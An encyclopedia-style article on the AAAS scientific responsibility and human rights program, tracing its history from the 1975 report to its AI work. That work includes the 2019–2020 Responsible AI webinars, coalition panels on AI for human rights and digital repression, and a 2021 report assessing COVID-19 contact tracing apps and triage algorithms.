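# The AAAS scientific responsibility and human rights program and its work on artificial intelligence

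## What the program is and why it took up AI

The American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS), founded in 1848 and based in Washington, D.C., is a membership society for all the sciences and the publisher of the journal *Science*. By its own count, nearly 250 other societies and academies of science are affiliated with it. One of its units, the Center for Scientific Responsibility and Justice, was long called the Scientific Responsibility, Human Rights and Law Program. In 2014, AAAS wrote on its *Scientific Responsibility, Human Rights & Law Program* page that the unit addresses the "ethical, legal and human rights issues" that arise when people do science and apply it.

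The program began working on artificial intelligence (AI) in 2019. It held webinars and conference sessions, published a report in 2021 on AI in the COVID-19 pandemic, and in 2023 issued a decision tree, a branching set of questions for organizations considering using AI. It came to the subject through a much older argument about scientists' responsibilities to the public.

### The 1975 report

AAAS took positions on public questions well before it had a program for them. *Of Tools and Houses* (Friesen, Frezzo and Gran, 2012), a study by three sociologists of their field's part in AAAS's human rights work, mentions a 1947 committee on the civil liberties of scientists. It also mentions that AAAS challenged Atlanta's segregation laws in 1955 by holding meetings there with the full participation of black scientists. In 1970, after members had traveled to Vietnam to study the use of defoliants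 in the war, AAAS issued a report critical of the practice.

In 1975 an ad hoc committee tried to address the subject in general terms in a report called *Scientific Freedom and Responsibility*. *Social Responsibility*, a later report from the program (Wyndham, Albro and colleagues, 2015), quotes the committee's view that scientists' special freedom to do research is "an acquired right" rather than one they are born with. Society approves this right because research produces knowledge that may benefit society. On this view scientists owe society something in return for their freedom, and the committee called the freedom and the responsibility "basically inseparable".

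The committee ranked scientists' responsibilities above their rights, writing that "the responsibilities are primary" in a passage that AAAS quotes in its list of ethics documents. In the committee's view, scientists can claim no special rights except those they need to meet the responsibilities that come with special knowledge. A researcher who wants to work on something without interference would therefore have to name the duty that this freedom serves. A government might use the same reasoning against research it dislikes. The committee's wording gives some protection, since it includes the advancement of knowledge in what society approves, but it does not rule out such use.

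The report led AAAS to amend its constitution and make fostering scientific freedom and responsibility part of its mission, according to Mark Frankel (2015), who was head of the program when he wrote *AAAS、科学与社会* ("AAAS, Science and Society") for a Chinese journal. AAAS also set up a permanent Committee on Scientific Freedom and Responsibility, which went on to advise the program. Frankel adds that the 1975 committee wanted scientists to tell the public about the risks of applying science as well as the benefits, a duty that matters a good deal for AI. A human rights program followed in 1976, inspired partly by the report. According to Friesen and colleagues, it has helped defend thousands of scientists, engineers and health professionals whose work or liberty was under threat.

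### The coalition

Few scientific societies worked to defend colleagues. When AAAS launched its Science and Human Rights Coalition in January 2009, only 14 societies took an active part in such efforts, while AAAS had more than 260 affiliates. Mona Younis, then director of the human rights program, cited these figures to Inside Higher Ed as a sign of how much room there was to grow.

The coalition is a network of scientific, engineering and health societies, and individual scientists can take part as affiliates. It had been in preparation since a 2005 conference and began with nearly 50 member societies, including the American Sociological Association and the American Educational Research Association. *Scientists Come Out for Human Rights*, in The Nation, reports that 75 associations sent people to the launch.

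Besides protecting scientists, the founders wanted to lend scientific skills to human rights groups that could not afford them. Speakers at the launch gave examples. Jana Asher, a statistician, had helped design surveys on wartime abuses in Sierra Leone, where some rural people do not track time by calendar years. Her team dated events by asking whether rebels had come to a village before or after the invasion of Freetown, the capital. Lars Bromley of AAAS used satellite pictures to record what villages in Darfur looked like before and after attacks, because a government can dismiss a witness's account as hearsay more easily than it can dismiss a photograph.

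Some people at the launch were uncomfortable with the idea. "Scientists can't be seen as advocates," one of them said, and The Nation's reporter saw heads nodding around the room. The same article raised the harder problem that governments and companies that violate human rights also fund much of scientific research, and so influence which questions scientists ask. Friesen and colleagues also worried that a small activist group might lose its character inside a body as large and as close to the federal government as AAAS. They were hopeful on balance, but as participants in the coalition they were hardly neutral.

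### The right to science and the test of proportionality

The coalition organized itself around one neglected right, the right to science, to avoid repeating what others were doing. This is the human right to share in scientific progress and its benefits. It appears in Article 27 of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights (1948) and in Article 15 of the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights (1966), a treaty. Article 15 also obliges governments to respect "the freedom indispensable for scientific research". Friesen and colleagues interpret it as also including a right to protection from the misuse of science and technology.

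*Scientific freedom* (2010), an essay by Jessica Wyndham, then a project director and later head of the program, explains why scientists should argue from human rights. Governments can easily dismiss moral appeals and calls for social justice, but human rights are standards recognized worldwide, and governments that have joined human rights treaties have legal duties under them. The argument is sound, but it is weaker in the United States, which signed the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights in 1977 and has never ratified it.

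Few people had worked out what the right required in practice. In June 2007, UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, began a process to settle this, and AAAS was the only scientific organization among about 40 participants. The AAAS board responded in April 2010 with a statement calling on scientists to take up the right. The coalition then ran 18 focus groups, asking 145 scientists, engineers and health professionals based in the United States what they thought the right meant and what obstacles it faced. It presented the results to the UN in October 2013.

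In July 2017 the coalition met in Washington to help a UN committee prepare an authoritative statement on the right to science. The American Educational Research Association, a founding member of the coalition, reported on the meeting (AERA (2017), in *AAAS Science and Human Rights Coalition Examines the "Right to Science"*). The open questions it listed apply directly to new technology. They included how to use the right to assess and address the potentially harmful effects of a technology, and how the right should inform legitimate limits on research and its applications.

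Human rights lawyers use a standard test, proportionality, to judge limits on rights. A limit must serve a legitimate aim and go no further than that aim requires. During a measles outbreak, for example, a town might order doctors to report each patient's name to the health office. The order limits patients' privacy, but it can pass the test because the office needs the names to trace and warn the patients' contacts. Printing the names in the newspaper would serve the same aim but fail the test, because the office could warn those contacts without exposing the patients to everyone else.

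### The 2017 statement and the step to AI

On October 12, 2017, the AAAS board adopted a four-line Statement on Scientific Freedom and Responsibility. The standing committee that grew out of the 1975 report was behind the statement. Its members knew of no earlier statement of this kind from a scientific organization, according to Anne Q. Hoy's news story for AAAS, which the Black Science Fiction Society reposted as *Freedom and Responsibility*. Carnegie Mellon University, which had a historian on the committee, described it as an advisory committee to the program.

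The board defined scientific freedom as the freedom to inquire, to pursue and apply knowledge, and to communicate openly. Scientists must use that freedom responsibly, which the board said means they should "conduct and apply science with integrity", for the good of people everywhere, with care for the environment and "with respect for human rights". The 1975 committee had already tied freedom to responsibility. The 2017 text makes respect for human rights one test of whether a scientist has met that responsibility, and the word "apply" extends the duty beyond the laboratory. The text is still very general. A notice posted by Aiello (2017) acknowledged that everyday science brings "challenges and ambiguities", and AAAS set up a web portal of supporting material to help people with them. The statement remains in force, and AAAS used it in 2026 to define the purpose of its annual award for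 scientific freedom and responsibility.

These ideas make AI a natural subject for the program. If scientists are responsible for how their work is used, then the people who develop a face recognition system have some responsibility for what a police force does with it. And if human rights are the standard, people can judge that use without first inventing a new ethics for AI. They can ask which rights the system limits, for what aim, and whether something less intrusive would achieve it. Answering these questions takes facts as well as law, since a system that often misidentifies people may not achieve its aim. The coalition wanted scientists to supply such facts to human rights groups.

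The program's own research shows two weaknesses in this argument. First, Wyndham and colleagues concede that no core human rights treaty explicitly sets out scientists' responsibilities. Second, the treaties place duties on governments, but private companies build most AI systems, so a human rights standard often applies to AI developers only through national law or with their consent.

Scientists' own views are the other weak point in the case for taking up AI. Wyndham and colleagues asked scientists, engineers and health professionals around the world to rate ten possible responsibilities. Nearly all respondents (95.6%) thought it important to consider the risks of adverse consequences from their work. Taking steps to keep others from using their findings or products inappropriately had the least support. A large majority (82.4%) still considered it important, but the case for taking up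 AI depends most on this duty, and a notably high share of respondents in health care were unsure about it. The respondents were a convenience sample of people who chose to answer a questionnaire circulated by scientific organizations, so the figures cannot be generalized to all scientists.

### AI in the courts

Some of AAAS's AI work in these years was for judges. In 2022 the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a US government agency, paid AAAS to prepare teaching materials on AI for them. The materials were a set of papers, including AAAS's *Artificial Intelligence, Trustworthiness, and Litigation* (2022), and three podcasts. This work is linked to the program through a staff member, Alain Norman, whose *AI and the Courts* (2024) summarized the podcasts for the American Bar Association. Fancy Comma's *Bringing Trustworthy Science to Courts* (2024) describes a session that Norman,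 then working at the center, moderated at a conference on science and the courts in September 2023.

The first podcast dealt with risk scores, which estimate how likely a person is to suffer harm or to cause it. A judge may see one when deciding whether to release a defendant before trial. The panelists warned that a seemingly neutral input can bias the score. For example, a zip code can stand in for social class, and an arrest doesn't mean the person was convicted. They also pointed out that a score is only a prediction, and the judge still has to weigh the harm that detention or release would do to the defendant and everyone else.

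The second podcast covered the tools that law firms use to search documents, and the third was about whether AI might replace judges. The panelists thought AI could suit small disputes in which the parties agree on the facts, though they wanted a right of appeal to a human even then. Britain already had AI-assisted resolution for claims of up to £25,000. Norman also reports the panelists' advice to consider both how likely an error is and how much harm it would cause. AAAS issued the papers in September 2022, two months before the release of ChatGPT. The podcasts, as Norman describes them, cover scoring, search and prediction but not the chatbots that lawyers have since started using.

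### Names, leadership and present state

The program has changed its name more than once. In 2009 AAAS listed two programs, one for science and human rights and one for scientific freedom, responsibility and law. It merged them in 2011. At a reception in February 2012, AAAS said the new program had a mandate to extend its work on ethics, human rights and law "and the connections among them". The name Center for Scientific Responsibility and Justice was in use by January 2023, when an archivists' bibliography recorded it from the AAAS website.

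Frankel led the merged program in 2015. Wyndham was interim director by August 2017 and led the program through its AI work. The current director appears to be Theresa Harris, a human rights lawyer who joined AAAS in 2011. openDemocracy's *Theresa Harris* gives her earlier title as senior program associate. The University of Maryland's *Theresa Harris, AAAS*, an undated biography for a 2026 conference, lists her as director. It lists the center's projects as science in the courts and the social responsibilities of scientists. AI is not among them, although Harris advises an American Bar Association task force on AI and law.

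So the center, which AAAS also mentioned in a fellowship newsletter in late 2024, still seems to be active. The coalition's status is less clear. *AAA and the AAAS Human Rights Coalition*, an undated page from the American Anthropological Association, describes it in the present tense, but a web search for coalition activity in 2025 and 2026 found none. The coalition may have become inactive, or AAAS may publicize it less.

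Other parts of AAAS have worked on AI separately from the program. The AAAS public engagement center ran the Leshner fellowships, which went to 12 AI researchers for 2020–2021, according to AIhub's *2020-2021 Leshner fellows to engage public on artificial intelligence* (2020). AAAS science policy fellows held a symposium in 2020, and AAAS advertised a January 2026 webinar on AI governance from its Center for Science Diplomacy.

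## Public discussions of AI, from facial recognition to human rights work

The program began its own work on AI in September 2019 with "Responsible AI", a series of half-hour interviews that AAAS broadcast live, at first on its Facebook page. Wyndham moderated the first and took part in at least two others. Five sessions are known, the last from December 2020. Meanwhile, the coalition had been asking whether human rights groups should use such technology themselves.

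### The Responsible AI webinars

The first session, on September 10, 2019, was about facial recognition software, which turns a picture of a face into a list of numbers and compares that list with others made from stored pictures. In the event notice, which survives as Michigan Tech's *Responsible AI*, AAAS asked what developers and users must do to ensure that the technology is developed and applied transparently, ethically and justly. Wyndham's guests were Neema Singh Guliani, a lawyer who worked on surveillance and privacy at the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), and P. Jonathon Phillips, a facial recognition researcher at the National Institute of Standards and Technology.

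AAAS raised two worries in the notice, that the technology is inaccurate and that it can be used for general surveillance. Suppose that 50,000 people pass a station camera in a day, ten of them wanted by the police, and that the software wrongly flags one innocent person in 1,000. Even if it identifies all ten, it also flags about 50 innocent people, so five out of six alarms are false. Better software could nearly eliminate the false alarms, but it would also make it easier for the police to follow anyone they chose. An engineer can fix the inaccuracy, but dealing with surveillance requires a decision about what the police may do, so it made sense to invite a specialist in each. The notice came out before the event, so it includes the questions but not the speakers' answers.

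The second session, on October 8, covered intelligent toys and AI for children. The guest was Kerstin Dautenhahn, a professor at the University of Waterloo in Canada. The university's *Responsible AI| AAAS interview with Professor Kerstin Dautenhahn* (2019) gives few other details.

AAAS had announced a third session for November 12. This was probably "Opening the Medical 'Black-Box'", which Hitachi's undated page *Opening the Medical Black Box* calls the most recent program in the series. A black box here is a system that gives an answer without reasons a doctor could check. The speakers were Hsiu-Khuern Tang, a researcher at Hitachi's American laboratory, W. Nicholson Price II, a law professor at the University of Michigan, and Ilana Harrus of AAAS. Harrus, an astrophysicist by training, had spent more than 15 years at NASA and the National Science Foundation. According to the Federation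 of American Scientists' *Ilana Harrus*, she was the senior program associate for an AI initiative within the program, and she later co-wrote its COVID-19 report.

A second round followed in 2020, and AICitta's *Responsible AI* summarizes its opening discussion, on environmental monitoring. Michael Izatt of Hitachi Vantara and Bistra Dilkina of the University of Southern California described software that searches satellite images for early signs of deforestation, wildfires or illegal activity in protected areas. They agreed on two obstacles: AI uses a lot of power, which itself harms the environment, and deep learning, the method behind most current systems, needs a lot of data. They wanted models that work with less data and computing, and they wanted researchers to share models and data, especially with developing countries.

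### The sponsor

Hitachi, the Japanese engineering and technology company, sponsored all three sessions in 2019. It builds and sells AI, so it had a stake in how the public understands responsible AI. In *Rapidly Expanding SDGs, Society 5.0, and AI Markets*, an interview about Hitachi's AI research, a speaker says that AI for social infrastructure must be very reliable and able to give reasons for its decisions. The medical session addressed much the same problem.

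Biometric Update's *Pushing ethics up the AI development chain* reports on an Australian consulting firm that asked whether companies were repeating what tobacco firms did in the late 1900s, when they paid reputable institutions for research that obscured the harm of smoking. The firm was mainly concerned about facial recognition used for surveillance. The comparison fits the webinars poorly, because Hitachi was paying for conversations, not for findings. A more likely danger is that a sponsor steers the discussions toward topics that suit it, or gains a reputation for responsibility just by appearing.

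The choice of speakers gives some reassurance about Hitachi's sponsorship. The series opened with a civil liberties lawyer discussing one of the most contested uses of AI, and a company that wanted only good publicity would not begin there. Hitachi employees appeared in two of the five known sessions, each time with a university researcher, and AI's energy use was acknowledged as a problem in the session on the environment. Still, both employees spoke as AI experts in sessions about uses of AI that Hitachi had reason to promote. There is no information in the notices about how much Hitachi paid or whether it helped choose topics and guests, and it is unclear whether it also sponsored the 2020 sessions. Hitachi later wrote ethical principles for its own AI and began applying them, according to Hitachi Hyoron's *AI Governance for "Trust from Society" in AI*. It may have done so out of sincere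 interest in the subject, a wish to look responsible, or both.

### Human rights groups as users of AI

The coalition had debated much of this before the program took up AI. In January 2015, the coalition held a two-day meeting in Washington on big data, the collection and analysis of very large amounts of information. According to USC, whose researcher Mark Latonero spoke there, one plenary covered big data as a threat to human rights and another covered its use in support of them. Data-Pop Alliance's *A New and Sometimes Awkward Relationship* preserves AAAS's own account of the meeting.

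Latonero showed how analyzing classified ads can reveal patterns that suggest organized child sex trafficking. Samir Goswami, then at the data company LexisNexis, described a pilot product that scanned over 26,000 sources a day to warn clients of human rights abuses and other risks in their supply chains. At Amnesty International, he and volunteer data scientists had used 30 years of bulletins about people in danger to develop a pilot method for predicting human rights risks.

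Megan Price, a statistician at the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, warned that big data is "not synonymous with complete or representative data". For example, if a militia cuts off the internet in a district, few videos will come out of the area, and software that counts videos of violence will rate the district as calm.

The speakers disagreed about whether harm begins when data is collected or when it is used. In 2014, the White House had recommended that policy on big data focus mainly on how people use the data. Jeramie Scott of the Electronic Privacy Information Center disagreed, arguing that collection by itself can have a "chilling effect", because people who expect to be watched may censor themselves. If Scott is right, a good purpose is not enough to justify a human rights project that collects data on a whole population.

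Emmanuel Letouzé, a co-founder of the think tank Data-Pop Alliance, objected even to companies donating their customers' data to good causes, because "it's not their data to start with". He thought the most fundamental right was to have a say in what counts as a harm. Goswami said that asking people's permission has a practical problem, because someone who agrees to one use of their data may not know what others will later do with it.

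The coalition returned to these questions at its tenth-anniversary conference in Washington in 2019, which had 200 attendees. The Partnership on AI, a nonprofit whose partners include AI companies, ran a panel there, and more than 850 people watched it on AAAS's live stream. *How Should Human Rights Advocacy Balance the Opportunities & Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (Tekisalp, 2019) gives a fairly full account of the panel. Goswami, by then the Partnership's chief operating officer, moderated the panel, which was to discuss whether human rights organizations with few resources could use AI at all, and where it would help them most.

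Shabnam Mojtahedi of Benetech, a nonprofit that builds software for human rights groups, gave the most concrete example. Investigators had a million videos from the war in Syria. Many people repost the same clip, which wastes investigators' time and can make one attack look like several, so Benetech was building a tool to find the duplicates. Mojtahedi said that nobody can get consent from the victims in such videos, and for them "the idea of opting out does not exist". Benetech therefore designed its models so that they could not identify particular people, and it did not keep the videos it processed. This protects victims, but investigators presumably have to identify the perpetrators some other way.

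Nadya Bliss of Arizona State University described a project there that combined anonymized data from many sources to find patterns in human trafficking. She hoped AI could help identify the people and routes involved. Jennifer Ding spoke for Numina, a company that sells cities data from street cameras and sensors. Numina anonymizes the data and stores it on location instead of sending it to a central server. Ding believed such systems would "profit in the long run" because cities trust them more. She may be right, but she was describing her own company's product, and Tekisalp reports no figures to support her claim.

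The panelists agreed that groups should choose mature technology that fits the problem, involve the affected people early, and start from those people's vulnerabilities instead of from what the technology can do. Mojtahedi added that if Benetech concluded it could not deploy something ethically, "the answer is no". This advice is reasonable, but a small organization would need technical staff to follow much of it. None of the panelists came from such an organization; they worked for Intel, a university, a start-up and a software nonprofit. Their examples suggest that small groups can use AI mainly when somebody else builds it.

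Later experience supports the same conclusion. HURIDOCS's *AI for Human Rights* describes Uwazi, a shared platform that over 400 advocacy groups and projects use to manage human rights information. HURIDOCS, a nonprofit, has been building machine-learning tools into the platform, though some of those users may not use the AI. Price's group also works in partnership, helping advocacy organizations find questions that data can answer, according to Stanford HAI's *AI for Good Seminar Series* (2020). Geneva Graduate Institute (2024) examined ten uses of AI for human rights and concluded that AI can advance human rights if people develop and deploy it responsibly, which leaves most of the 2019 panel's questions open.

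### The same techniques in other hands

On December 10, 2020, International Human Rights Day, Wyndham discussed AI for human rights with Price and Enrique Piracés, who ran a technology program at Carnegie Mellon University's human rights center. Carnegie Mellon's *Enrique Piracés Participates in AAAS International Human Rights Day Forum* (2020) lists three uses of AI that might improve on existing tools. It also describes the speakers' discussion of how AI could undermine human rights and how to prevent this, but does not include their conclusions.

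In April 2023, the coalition devoted a webinar to digital repression, with Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank. In George Mason University's *Artificial Intelligence and the Rise of Digital Repression* (2023), the organizers wrote that AI has given states more power to track their citizens. They named three techniques, which closely match the three uses from 2020.

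| Technique | Use for human rights (2020 session) | Use by states (2023 session) |
|---|---|---|
| Recognizing people in images | Identifying and processing refugees faster when they seek asylum | Biometric identification of citizens |
| Scanning online text | Finding human trafficking operations and alerting authorities | Monitoring social media |
| Predicting events from data | Warning early that abuse is likely | Predictive policing |

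In the first row, even the data might be the same, since pictures that help an asylum office register refugees quickly would also help the government they fled from to find them. Human rights groups are targets too. At an event of the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, Ron Deibert of the University of Toronto's Citizen Lab pointed out that much activism happens on platforms "not designed for security". The National Academies' *Human Rights in Age of Social Media, Big Data, and AI* (2019) reports that he also said governments and the surveillance companies they hire use digital tools against activists. An archive of witness statements would be very useful to the people the witnesses accuse, which is a good reason for Benetech not to keep videos.

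Careful design of this kind limits what others can do with a human rights group's own tools and data, but it does not stop a police force from buying or building its own system. The 2023 organizers looked to governments, international organizations and civil society for new norms to address that problem, and they noted that democracies as well as autocracies were adopting the technology. They also acknowledged strong disagreement over what the norms should be.

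### What the discussions could do

In 2015 Latonero said that data scientists who intervene in human rights issues without knowing the context kept him up at night, as did human rights professionals who use big data without examining its assumptions. Conversation is a good remedy for this. The program and the coalition brought together a civil liberties lawyer and a face recognition specialist, and a maker of street sensors and people who study war crimes and trafficking. Some of the contacts lasted, since Price and Goswami both came back years after the 2015 meeting.

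Nobody tests a claim in a half-hour interview, and the audience can't check, for example, whether a company's data is really anonymous. The effects of the series are also hard to trace. Michigan Tech invited students, faculty and staff to watch the facial recognition session together and discuss it afterward, which is probably the kind of use AAAS had in mind. There is no comparable sign that a developer or a government changed anything because of the series. Goswami made a related point at the 2019 panel, saying that acting on what AI reveals is "a matter of political will and prioritization".

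As far as the public record shows, AI did not become a regular topic at the coalition's conferences. FABBS's *Science and Human Rights Coalition Highlights Responsibility of Science to Society* (2020), an account by an affiliated federation of psychology and brain science societies, describes the online conference of October 2020. It mentions sessions on racism, climate justice, housing and the ethics of COVID-19 trials, but none on AI. The coalition met again on October 23–24, 2023, in Washington and online. InformalScience's *2023 AAAS Science, Technology and Human Rights Conference* (2023) gives the dates and place but no program, so it is unclear whether AI was on it.

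The coalition's webinars with George Mason University lasted longer, and the *Science, Technology, and Human Rights Webinar Series* lists events from June 2022 to May 2025. They include one on a Mexican platform for recording violence and discrimination against LGBTQ+ people and one on statistical models of forced displacement. Because the university hosts the series, a search for the coalition's own activity can easily miss it, but the coalition was apparently still lending its name to events in spring 2025.

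In October 2024 two George Mason researchers, John Dale and Samuel Carter, used the series to argue that efforts to remove bias from AI as a computational problem are inherently limited, because the bias comes from social conditions that shaped the algorithms. They wanted public policy at every level from the community to the federal government, with regular checks on its effects. At the 2019 panel, Chloe Autio of Intel had said that employing people from different backgrounds leads to better products, and that mixed teams were helping to make Intel's AI less biased. A company can start Autio's approach on its own, whereas Dale and Carter's depends on governments that, as Feldstein had pointed out in an earlier webinar, are also using AI to watch their citizens.

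## The 2021 report on AI in the COVID-19 pandemic

The program's most substantial study of AI is *Artificial Intelligence and COVID-19: Applications and Impact Assessment*, a 2021 report by Ilana Harrus and Jessica Wyndham. In HealthITAnalytics' *Training, Privacy Key to Artificial Intelligence Use Post-COVID*, Wyndham says there was a clear demand for AI to fight the pandemic when it began, but "no one was looking at the entire picture" of how people were using AI and what ethical and human rights questions followed. She and Harrus wanted to find out what worked and what didn't, especially for underserved groups, in time for the next health crisis.

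### What the report covers

The report has three parts. In the first, Harrus and Wyndham reviewed the literature on AI used or proposed against COVID-19 and sorted it into five areas. McGregor (2022) quotes the list in *Regulating Digital and AI Technologies*: forecasting the spread of the virus, diagnosing the disease, containing and monitoring its spread, developing drugs and treatments, and social and medical management, such as relieving staff and keeping supplies moving.

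The second part surveys ethical frameworks for medical AI and the human rights principles that apply in a pandemic. One inventory that McGregor cites held 173 sets of AI guidelines by August 2021. Human rights lawyers also had the Siracusa Principles of 1984, which cover how far a government may limit rights in an emergency for reasons such as public health. McGregor thinks such general standards are hard to apply to a particular technology. She writes that when governments did see risks in pandemic technology, they tended to focus on privacy and data protection, which cover only some of the rights involved.

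In the third part, Harrus and Wyndham examined contact tracing apps and medical triage algorithms. For each, they considered the algorithms and data behind it, the society in which people use it, and the rights it may affect, according to the American Society of Mechanical Engineers' notice *New Report Highlights Artificial Intelligence and COVID-19*. Both uses raise serious concerns, especially for marginalized people. Harrus and Wyndham called the human impacts "potentially immense", for the individual patient in triage and for a whole society in contact tracing.

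AAAS's public engagement center had already commissioned a study of opinion polls on the same two uses, *Landscape Assessment of Public Opinion Work on Use of AI* (Newman, Howell and colleagues, 2020). An AAAS initiative on AI, supported by Microsoft, funded the study. Harrus probably worked for this initiative, but it is unclear whether Microsoft's money also helped pay for the COVID-19 report.

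### How a contact tracing app works

In ordinary contact tracing, health officials interview an infected person and then call everyone that person remembers being near. A contact tracing app does this automatically, and it can include strangers on a bus. The American Academy of Family Physicians' *Can contact tracing apps slow the spread of COVID-19?* describes the most common design. Each phone uses Bluetooth, a short-range radio, to send nearby phones a string of random numbers that changes every 10 to 20 minutes. If a user tests positive and reports it, the phone uploads its last two weeks of numbers, and the app warns people whose phones were close by.

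As McGregor points out, many contact tracing apps are simply "digital", with little or no AI. AI comes in when a central system stores the data and uses machine learning to find clusters of infection or predict the next ones. The report's emphasis on these apps makes sense because the versions that use AI also gather the most data about people, and McGregor notes that such data is easy to put to other uses.

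A Bluetooth contact-tracing app estimates how close another phone is from the strength of its signal, which weakens with distance. A phone in a back pocket can seem farther away than it is because its owner's body blocks some of the signal, while a neighbor's phone can register as a close contact through a thin wall that would stop the virus. Harrus and Wyndham wanted the people responsible for an app to measure how well signal strength matches distance and publish the result before anyone relied on the app.

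Distance is also only a rough guide to the risk of infection. Two people a meter apart in a windy park may be safer than two people three meters apart in a closed room all evening, so *Automated Exposure Notification for COVID-19* reviews other measurements that an app could use to determine what counts as a contact.

### Databases, broadcasts and compulsion

Harrus and Wyndham singled out three details of contact tracing apps as especially important for ethics and human rights: whether the app uses a central database, how it broadcasts, and whether people have to use it.

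With a central database, health officials can study how the virus is spreading, but anyone with access can also learn who met whom. If each phone instead keeps its own list and checks it for matches, nobody, including epidemiologists, can see the whole network. A person with a few receivers could also follow any phone that always broadcasts the same number. Both privacy problems get worse if people are required to use the app. McGregor's extreme case is a compulsory app that feeds a machine-learning system, which could give a government data on the movements and associations of nearly everyone.

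In practice, the line between voluntary and compulsory use is not so clear. In England and Wales, nobody had to install the NHS COVID-19 app, launched in September 2020. But in spring 2021 the government began requiring people to leave their details when entering some public places, which they could do conveniently by scanning a code with the app. The number of active users then rose to 18 million, and Kendall, Tsallis and colleagues (2023), in *Epidemiological impacts of the NHS COVID-19 app in England and Wales*, think the rule was probably the reason. Privacy policies can also be broken. North Dakota's app shared users' data with third parties in violation of its own policy, according to Digital Trends.

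Bambauer and Ray make the opposite complaint, that Apple and Google put privacy above everything else when they designed the system behind many of the apps. An app built on this system can warn someone only if the infected person also installed it, got a diagnosis and reported the result. They conclude that users rarely learn anything from such an app.

Use of the NHS app, which ran on the Apple and Google system, peaked in June 2021, when 29% of people old enough to use it had tracing switched on. If they had mixed at random with everyone else, both people would have had tracing on in about 8% of encounters (0.29 × 0.29). Only about half of the users who reported a positive test agreed to let the app warn others, which reduces the share of encounters that could lead to a warning to about 4%. The real share was probably higher, because friends and colleagues tend to install the same apps,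 but the app would still have missed most encounters.

The objection is serious even on human rights grounds. An app that hardly ever warns anyone may fail the proportionality test, however little it intrudes, because it does so little to achieve its aim.

### Whether the warnings are useful

Harrus and Wyndham accepted that the apps detect when two phones are near each other. They thought the more relevant question was whether the results are "medically useful", and found too little research to answer it.

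An invented example shows why detecting phones isn't enough. Suppose 10,000 people use an app and 200 of them have been in close contact with an infected person. The app flags 70% of those 200 people. It also wrongly flags 5% of everyone else, perhaps because of signals that came through walls.

| | Warned | Not warned | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| True contacts | 140 | 60 | 200 |
| Everyone else | 490 | 9,310 | 9,800 |
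| Total | 630 | 9,370 | 10,000 |

Of the 630 warnings, only 140 (22%) are right. As with the station camera used to find wanted people, most of the alarms are false because true cases are rare. If the virus were more common and 1,000 of the users were true contacts, the same app would send 1,150 warnings, and 700 (61%) would be right. Judging an app therefore requires knowing how many people have been exposed as well as the app's error rates.

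Even a correct warning shows only that someone was exposed, and most people who are exposed don't become infected. Harrus and Wyndham therefore asked for separate published error rates for how well an app identifies contacts and how well it identifies people who need to quarantine. *Perceptions of the Agency and Responsibility of the NHS COVID-19 App*, a study of Twitter posts, notes that users reported incorrect alerts and had to isolate for ten days, which affected their income and well-being.

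### Later evidence on tracing apps

Much better evidence came out after the report, most of it on the NHS app. Kendall and colleagues studied the app's first year, in which it sent about 7 million warnings. In late 2020, an estimated 5–7% of the people it warned later reported a positive test. The true share of infected people was probably higher, because for much of the year the authorities did not advise people to get tested after a warning. Throughout the year, people who received a warning were at least twice as likely to report a positive test as a random person over 16 was to test positive, and in May 2021 they were 26 times as likely.

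Kendall and colleagues estimate that the app prevented about 1 million cases, 44,000 hospital admissions and 9,600 deaths. To get the number of cases, they multiplied five quantities for each day:

1. the number of warnings;
2. the share of warned people who were infected;
3. how much of their infectious period was left before they would have found out some other way;
4. how far they cut down on risky contacts because of the warning;
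5. how many further infections each of them would have started.

The app recorded the first of these directly, but the fourth is largely an assumption. Kendall and colleagues assumed the average user cut risky contacts by 60% after a warning, and by 40% once the Delta variant had arrived and the rules had loosened. More and less cautious assumptions give estimates from 450,000 to 1.4 million cases prevented. Some of the researchers also worked at the UK Health Security Agency, which had taken over the service that developed the app.

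A change to the app's settings provides evidence that depends less on assumptions. After the developers made the change on October 29, 2020, the app sent 2.9 times as many warnings for each infected user. An earlier study, which Kendall and colleagues built on, estimated that the app's effect then grew by a factor of 2.4 to 2.8. If the app had done nothing, its apparent effect would probably not have grown along with the number of warnings.

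Reviews disagree about how well the evidence supports digital contact tracing. *The role of digital tools and emerging devices in COVID-19 contact tracing* covers 37 studies from 2020 and 2021 and reports that digital tracing reduced the spread of infection and deaths by over 60%, but 24 of those were modeling studies. Ashcroft, McSwiggan and colleagues (2025), in *Effectiveness of non-pharmaceutical interventions as implemented in the UK*, rated the certainty of the evidence for the NHS app as "very low". They based that rating on only two modeling studies, and neither was among the studies that estimated how many infections the app prevented.

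Ashcroft and colleagues also describe a natural experiment on contact tracing in general. When the English tracing system failed, it reached some people's contacts late, and the researchers used those people as a comparison group. They found no clear difference in infections, hospital admissions or deaths. This result gives reason to be cautious about the larger claims for tracing, although the experiment did not test the app.

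The NHS app was probably medically useful, though how useful is uncertain. It had unusually many users for a European app, so the result may not apply in places where few people installed one. It also did not track anyone's location, which counts against the view that strong privacy makes such apps pointless.

Privacy made the app harder to evaluate. Kendall and colleagues had only anonymous totals and little information on whether people followed the advice to isolate. Harrus and Wyndham asked for both strong privacy and published error rates, but error rates are much harder to provide when an app collects almost nothing about its users. Health authorities could address this by asking volunteers to share more data for a study.

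In its *Tracing The Tracers 2021 report* (2021), AlgorithmWatch, a nonprofit that studies automated systems, warned governments not to let mass health surveillance become normal. Estimates of prevented infections can't resolve this concern, because an app may save lives in an epidemic and still leave behind a tracking system that officials later use for other purposes.

### Triage algorithms and the data behind them

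Medical triage means deciding which patients to treat first, or at all, when care is scarce. A triage algorithm learns from the records of past patients which signs tended to come before a bad outcome, and uses those signs to estimate each new patient's risk.

Harrus and Wyndham warned that such an algorithm reflects the patients it was trained on and can be wrong about patients unlike them. For example, a hospital in a wealthy suburb might train a model on people who nearly all had a family doctor. The model would then associate a short medical record with good health. In a poor district, a short record may instead mean that the patient couldn't afford to see a doctor, and using the model there would make seriously ill people wait for care.

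The natural remedy is to collect data from more kinds of patients, but the report points out that researchers have a history of gathering health data, and even biological data, without patients' consent. Harrus and Wyndham wrote that the issue of data sharing exposes "deep mistrust in government, particularly in African American communities". In a well-known case from 1951, doctors in Baltimore took cancer cells from Henrietta Lacks, a Black woman, and passed them on to other researchers without asking her.

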